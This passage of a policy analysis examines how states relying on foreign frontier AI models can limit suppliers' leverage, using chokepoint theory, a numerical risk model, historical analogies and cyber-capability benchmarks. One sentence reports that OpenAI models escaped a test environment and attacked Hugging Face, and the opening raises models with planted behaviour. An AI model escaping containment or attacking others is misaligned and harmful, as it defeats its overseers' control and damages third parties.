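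For its most important decisions, a small state can ask models from rival countries the same question, since an American and a Chinese company are unlikely to have planted the same behaviour. For example, it could have both models review the code that runs its tax system. If the weaker model finds a serious flaw that the stronger one did not report, the state should ask the stronger model's provider why. Code that both models approve may still have flaws that neither found.

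## Leverage, dependence and other suppliers

A government that uses models from two rival countries can compare their answers, and it can also carry on with one if the other supplier cuts it off, so neither supplier can demand much from it. The threat to withdraw a model gives the supplier's home government influence only to the extent that losing the model would hurt the licensee. Licensees can prepare to reduce that harm, and they are more likely to do so after seeing the home government withdraw a model.

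### Chokepoints and surveillance

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019), the best-known account of this kind of power, describes the world economy as a set of networks. Newcomers tend to join the payment system, exchange or platform that most others already use, so a few of these grow into hubs that nearly everyone depends on. Companies build hubs because they are efficient, but a government with legal authority over a hub can use it against other countries.

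Farrell and Newman describe two ways a government can use a network hub for leverage. It can collect information that passes through the hub, which they call the "panopticon effect" after a prison design in which one guard can watch every inmate. It can also cut others off from the hub, or threaten to, which they call the "chokepoint effect".

A government also needs laws and agencies that let it give orders to the hub. As long as the United States and its allies agreed, they could both read the traffic on SWIFT, the service banks use to arrange international transfers, and exclude a country from it. On the internet, the United States collected enormous amounts of information through its technology companies, which a former director of the National Security Agency called "a home game for us", but no law let it force those companies to cut off another state.

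Frontier AI allows both surveillance and denial of access. Prompts that reach a provider's servers can reveal what a ministry is working on, and Woodward and Rogoyski interpret the June order as the closing of a chokepoint. The Commerce Department restricted access to AI models on a doubtful legal basis, a step the United States had not taken with the internet. Denying access also ends the surveillance, because a ministry that loses the model stops sending prompts. An intelligence agency that benefits from the prompts might therefore oppose a withdrawal that another department wants.

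A frontier model is easier to leave than SWIFT. A bank can't switch to another messaging service unless the banks it deals with switch too, while a tax office can change its AI model on its own. The obstacles are its own software, its staff's habits and the difference in quality between the models. Farrell and Newman note that the oil market has too many sellers to offer a single point of control. AI is somewhere between SWIFT and oil, and each additional good supplier moves it closer to oil.

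Farrell and Newman warned in 2019 that a state that cut others off from economic networks too often would weaken its power to do so. After the United States shut the Chinese company ZTE out of its supply chains, the Chinese government reconsidered its reliance on foreign chips. When Western governments threatened to exclude Russia from SWIFT over Ukraine, President Putin said that countries were already setting up alternative payment systems and that the Americans were "cutting the branch they are sitting on". Farrell and Newman thought the United States would lose most if its allies left, because those allies control important hubs and could build credible replacements for American ones.

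### A model of the threat

A simple model with invented numbers shows how leverage and preparation affect each other. Suppose access to a frontier model is worth V = 100 a year to a government, and the best alternative is worth A = 70. If access ends suddenly, the government falls back on the alternative and also loses D = 120 to stalled services, hurried repairs and mistakes. A year with a cut-off is then worth 70 − 120 = −50.

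If p is the yearly chance of a cut-off, borrowing is worth on average

(1 − p) × V + p × (A − D)

This is more than A as long as

p < (V − A) ÷ (V − A + D) = 30 ÷ 150 = 20%

The same numbers limit what a threat can achieve. A government that gives in keeps 100 instead of falling to −50, so the most it would give up is

V − A + D = 150

Suppose the government keeps a second supplier on standby and regularly practises switching to it, which reduces D to 20. Borrowing is then worthwhile up to a risk of 30 ÷ 50 = 60 percent, and the home government can extract at most 50 with a threat. Preparation therefore makes borrowing safer and reduces the home government's leverage. The table adds two cases in which the alternative has improved to 90.

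| Borrower's position | A | D | Highest yearly risk worth taking | Most a threat can extract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprepared | 70 | 120 | 20% | 150 |
| With a standby supplier | 70 | 20 | 60% | 50 |
| Better alternative, unprepared | 90 | 120 | 8% | 130 |
| Better alternative and a standby supplier | 90 | 20 | 33% | 30 |

A government that gives up 150 to keep the model ends the year at 100 − 150 = −50, the same as if it had been cut off. Before licensing a model, it should add the risk of such an extreme demand to the risk of a cut-off. If the provider's home government made these demands on a quarter of its customers each year, no unprepared government should license the model, even if the home government never cut anyone off.

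Customers without a backup supplier have the most to fear from a threat to cut off access, and they are also the first to have a reason to leave. Those who stay have a backup, so the home government can extract less from them the next time it makes a threat.

Good open-weight models make it easier to decide against borrowing, but they don't protect a borrower that has never practised using one. An unprepared borrower whose alternative is worth 90 gains so little from the frontier model that it should leave if the risk exceeds about 8 percent. If it stays, a threat can still extract 130 from it, because most of the damage comes from the disruption.

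In the model, a standby supplier that reduces D from 120 to 20 saves an average of 10 a year at a 10 percent yearly risk. The government should therefore be willing to pay up to a tenth of the value of its access for one.

The figure of 150 is an upper limit, and in practice few threats would gain that much. A borrower that expects a second demand will offer less for the first, and leaders may refuse out of pride. The home government also loses revenue and customers' trust when it cuts someone off, so few would believe a threat to do so over a minor disagreement.

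### Satellites and encryption

The history of satellite navigation fits the model fairly well. The United States built GPS for its armed forces and gave everyone a civilian signal, which it deliberately made less accurate until 2000. Even after that, the United States could still deny the service in a crisis, so Europe built Galileo, Russia revived GLONASS, and China built BeiDou. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost at tens of billions of dollars.

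In 2007 the United States tried to reassure its allies by announcing that its next generation of GPS satellites would not have the feature that degraded the civilian signal, but Europe continued with Galileo. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that such assurances are never fully credible. They think the problem is worse with AI because the supplier is a private company that answers to shareholders and creditors as well as to its government.

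GPS is broadcast free to anyone with a receiver. The United States can't cut off a single ministry, and jamming the signal in a region affects friends and enemies alike, so GPS is a poor tool for bargaining with individual governments. Navigation satellites also age slowly. Galileo began offering services in 2016 and is still useful, while a frontier model from 2016 would be obsolete. Continually duplicating frontier AI therefore costs far more than duplicating GPS, so the provider's home government can probably press its AI customers harder before they build their own models.

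Export controls are harder to maintain when customers can copy the product, as happened with encryption. In the 1990s American law treated strong encryption as a munition, and companies could generally export only weakened versions, many of which used 40-bit keys. In 1997 a graduate student in California found such a key in three and a half hours by trying combinations on a network of university computers. Foreign buyers had good reason to look for other suppliers, and strong encryption spread through academic papers and open-source software. American companies complained about lost sales, and the government had removed most of the controls by 2000.

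Encryption is a good precedent for open-weight models but a weak one for closed models. An encryption method is a short set of instructions that runs on any computer, whereas a closed frontier model is a huge secret file that needs expensive chips. Woodward and Rogoyski also argue that controls on AI models can be worthwhile even if they eventually fail, because a state that goes without the best models for months or years suffers real harm in the meantime.

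### Weapons and reactors

Arms sales resemble a licence more closely than GPS does, because the supplier deals with one government and can withhold spare parts and ammunition. *US Military Aid and Recipient State Cooperation* (Sullivan, Tessman and Li, 2011) compares how much American military aid countries received between 1990 and 2004 with how much they cooperated with the United States. With limited exceptions, countries that received more aid cooperated less. This may be because Washington gives the most to governments it needs, and those governments know it. The statistics can't prove that aid caused the lower cooperation, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that supplying a government reliably makes it comply.

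A government that depends on a foreign supplier can still resist it, as Turkey did in the 1970s. Turkey used American weapons when it invaded Cyprus in 1974, and Congress imposed an arms embargo the following year. Turkey responded by suspending American operations at military bases on its territory and beginning to build up its own arms industry. Congress lifted the embargo in 1978, and Turkish troops are still in Cyprus. Congress had demanded a great deal, and Turkey could withhold the bases in return. A threat to cut off access to a model is more likely to work if it is tied to a narrow condition, such as letting in an auditor.

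A government that buys weapons still has them after the supplier withdraws support. Iran was still flying American F-14 fighters decades after the 1979 revolution ended American support for them. A hosted model stops working the day the provider cuts off access, so the immediate pressure on the buyer is greater. However, most offices can manage without an AI model for a few weeks, while an army that runs out of ammunition may lose a war.

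Civil nuclear aid raises the separate question of whether help for a peaceful purpose ends up supporting a military one. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) analysed more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received such help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. Even apparently harmless help, such as training scientists, increased the risk.

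India, one of Fuhrmann's case studies, shows how this can happen. Canada supplied a research reactor for peaceful use, and India used plutonium from it in its 1974 nuclear test. Canada then ended nuclear cooperation with India, but India still had the reactor and the trained scientists.

*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) is more reassuring. Miller agrees that nuclear energy programmes make countries technically more capable of building a bomb, but argues that they also make a secret weapons effort easier to detect and sanctions more painful, since the country could lose foreign support for its power plants. The two studies disagree about the overall risk, but their explanations are compatible, because foreign help can make a country more able to build a bomb while continued dependence on that help gives its government a reason not to.

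Much of a provider's leverage depends on what the government keeps when access ends. A clerk who summarises files with a hosted model learns nothing about how to train one, so the provider is in a better position than Canada was in 1974, when India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied. The closest equivalents of that plutonium are the model's weights, a collection of outputs large enough for distillation, and any software flaws the model has found. A provider can withhold the weights and cap the outputs, but a cyber agency that has recorded a flaw can still use it after the account closes.

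### How good the substitutes are

In the model, A is the best alternative, which for many governments is now a Chinese open-weight model. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July 2026 and measured how far behind it was in cyber operations, where the gap probably matters most.

One part of the test used ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome into a working attack. The most serious outcome is running the attacker's code on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 achieved this for none of the flaws, while the most capable closed models achieved it for 20 on average.

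The other part was the simulated network attack described earlier. Kimi K3 finished it once in ten attempts, and the two best closed models finished it six and seven times. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 and the leading American models reached step 28.5. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released about a month before Kimi K3, averaged 11 steps.

Ten attempts are too few for a precise comparison, but both parts of the test show a large gap. The simulated network was easier to attack than a real one because it had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a path built in for the attacker. The American models ran without their system-level safeguards, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. For a ministry whose licensed model refuses to write exploits, Kimi K3 could therefore be a better substitute than these scores suggest.

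Open-weight models have been catching up with closed ones in cyber capabilities. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on separate cyber skills and on simulated networks, in its first public analysis of the gap, and found that it had shrunk in 2026 (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* reports that Chinese models have improved in CAISI's measurements since early 2025 but remain behind American ones. All these results predate GPT-6 Astra, so the best closed models may have widened their lead again.

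A weaker model can still be useful for defence. In July 2026 OpenAI models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face fended off the attack with considerable effort and help from open-weight models.

Moonshot has released Kimi K3's weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Woodward and Rogoyski say Moonshot recommends running the model on at least 64 chips, though 24 could hold its files. They give a price of $30,000 to $50,000 per chip for a very large cluster. At that price, 64 chips would cost about $2 million to $3 million, and a small buyer would probably pay more. A ministry without its own chips would have to rent them, perhaps from an American cloud company, and would then have another supplier that could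 cut it off.

### Did customers leave after June?

Some competitors used the June order to market their own models. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) lists several reactions. The day after the shutdown, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and promoted it as one any business could download and run. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana advertised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

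Graylin and Rosenwasser write that none of this was a coincidence. The order may have influenced the timing and advertising of the models, but the decision to build them must have come earlier, since nobody builds such a model in a day or two.

Chinese open-weight models reportedly grew from less than 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that lets customers switch between AI models, to about 61 percent among the top models in 2026. The growth started long before June. Developers who use such a service can change suppliers unusually easily, so the figure is weak evidence about governments. National projects are better evidence. Singapore's national model and K2-Think from the United Arab Emirates both build on the Chinese model Qwen, so the two countries have an alternative, but neither has given up American AI.

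### Beijing and Washington could both restrict the substitutes

A government that relies on Chinese open-weight models needs Beijing to keep allowing their release. Woodward and Rogoyski cite analysts who warn that Beijing could stop allowing it, for example if somebody used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. Chinese export law already gives the authorities broad powers, and a developer could also decide to stop releasing the weights of its best models.

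Model copies that governments had already downloaded would keep working but fall further behind newer models each year. A pension office might not notice for a long time, but a cyber defence agency would have trouble sooner because attackers would get the newer models.

The United States could also disrupt other governments' use of Chinese models. Woodward and Rogoyski describe reports from July 2026 that it was considering restrictions on access to Chinese open-weight models. An association of small technology companies and a group that included Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta objected. Such restrictions could affect a foreign ministry that downloads a model from an American website or runs it on an American cloud. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store the weights themselves and own enough chips to run them.

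### Proposals for credible supply

*Import Imperatives*, which Carnegie Endowment fellow Anton Leicht wrote before the June order, separates three risks that call for different remedies. First, a supplier might raise prices or sell a weaker version, but a customer that can easily switch to a competitor is well protected against this. Second, a supplier might ration access because it needs the computing power for something else, as the White House did in April when it blocked more users from getting Mythos. For this, Leicht recommends buying from data centres in several places, including some at home. The third risk, a complete cut-off, is the rarest and most serious, and calls for secure domestic facilities and a fallback developer in a friendly country.

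The table compares the main proposals using the terms of the model.

| Proposal | What it changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Access guarantee | Lowers the chance of a cut-off | The home government may break it in an emergency |
| Suppliers in rival countries | Lowers the cost of a cut-off | One home government may forbid dealing with the other |
| Stored weights and chips | Lowers the cost of a cut-off | The model ages, and the chips limit how many people can use it |
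| Joint frontier model | Raises the value of the alternative | Very expensive and vulnerable to American pressure |

Woodward and Rogoyski want producing countries to publish their criteria for restricting access, consult foreign governments first, make exceptions for allies and offer remedies. They also suggest keeping access open for allied cyber defenders when the general public loses it. If these commitments lowered the yearly risk from 25 to 10 percent, borrowing would become worthwhile again in the model for an unprepared government. The home government would gain a customer and keep its leverage of 150, as long as it rarely used that leverage.

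A guarantee therefore benefits both sides, but it can make the borrower careless. If its ministries trust the guarantee and stop practising with a substitute, D will rise, and so will the amount a future administration could extract. The list of exceptions is written for allies, so a non-allied government would have to negotiate its own.

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend using at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, plus an open-weight model as a fallback. In June 2026, the United States similarly told its own national security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and keep control over how those models operate.

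If two suppliers each had an independent 10 percent chance of being unavailable during a year, the chance of losing both would be 1 percent. A second American supplier would have helped in June, because the order covered only two models from one company, but it would not help if Washington ordered every American company to stop serving a particular government. For a non-allied state, that is the bigger worry.

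The home government can also protect its leverage by restricting the second supplier, as it did when it limited the United Arab Emirates' cooperation with China. Singapore works with both American and Chinese suppliers to spread its risk, according to *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (2026), a Tony Blair Institute paper by Song, Tsukioka and colleagues. The paper recommends open systems with interchangeable parts, which would let an agency replace the model without rebuilding everything around it. This precaution is inexpensive, and a home government would find it hard to oppose.

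**Stored capacity.** Leicht writes that "you can't stockpile AI capability", while Woodward and Rogoyski recommend storing weights. Both are right, because a government can store last year's model for an emergency but not next year's model or the millions of answers its offices will need. It has to own enough chips to produce those answers during the emergency. It could use the chips for routine work in normal times and reserve them for essential services during a cut-off. Woodward and Rogoyski also suggest that small states share such facilities, and mention a UAE-financed supercomputer in India.

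After the June order, Leicht (2026) estimated in *The Moonshot* that a group of democracies would need about $500 billion over four years to build a frontier model without the United States. More than half would pay for roughly 3 million advanced Nvidia chips and the data centres to house them. Another $65 billion would go to staff, many of them hired away from American developers, and $80 billion to measures to maintain voters' support, such as cheaper electricity. Leicht acknowledges that the figures are rough.

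The project would need American chips and, at first, American AI coding programs, and the US government could withhold both. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", in which members would threaten to restrict supplies of the chip-making machines and materials that American companies need. The United States could respond by offering one member a better deal to leave. Leicht thinks the European Union, Canada and Australia are the most likely founders and doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join. In an interview with Tom Reed, he estimated that every six months of delay would add about $100 billion to the project's cost. He doesn't expect governments to do it.

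Leicht rejects the cheaper option of a developer that stays some months behind the frontier. He argues that if the United States locks its best models away, a second-best model won't make up for losing them, and if it doesn't, importing them is cheaper. This argument leaves out temporary interruptions like the one in June, when access ended without warning and returned within weeks. A second-best model that is ready to use can reduce the harm from such an interruption, even if nobody would choose it when the best models are available. Leicht himself suggested in *Import Imperatives* that European allies could keep a company like Mistral as a joint fallback.

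Most non-allied governments would not be full members of such a project. Leicht would let other countries contribute money in return for guaranteed access one rank below the members', without full voting rights. An Indonesian ministry using the joint model would therefore still depend on foreign governments that could also withdraw it. But three producers would compete to supply the ministry instead of two, so each would have to ask for less in return.
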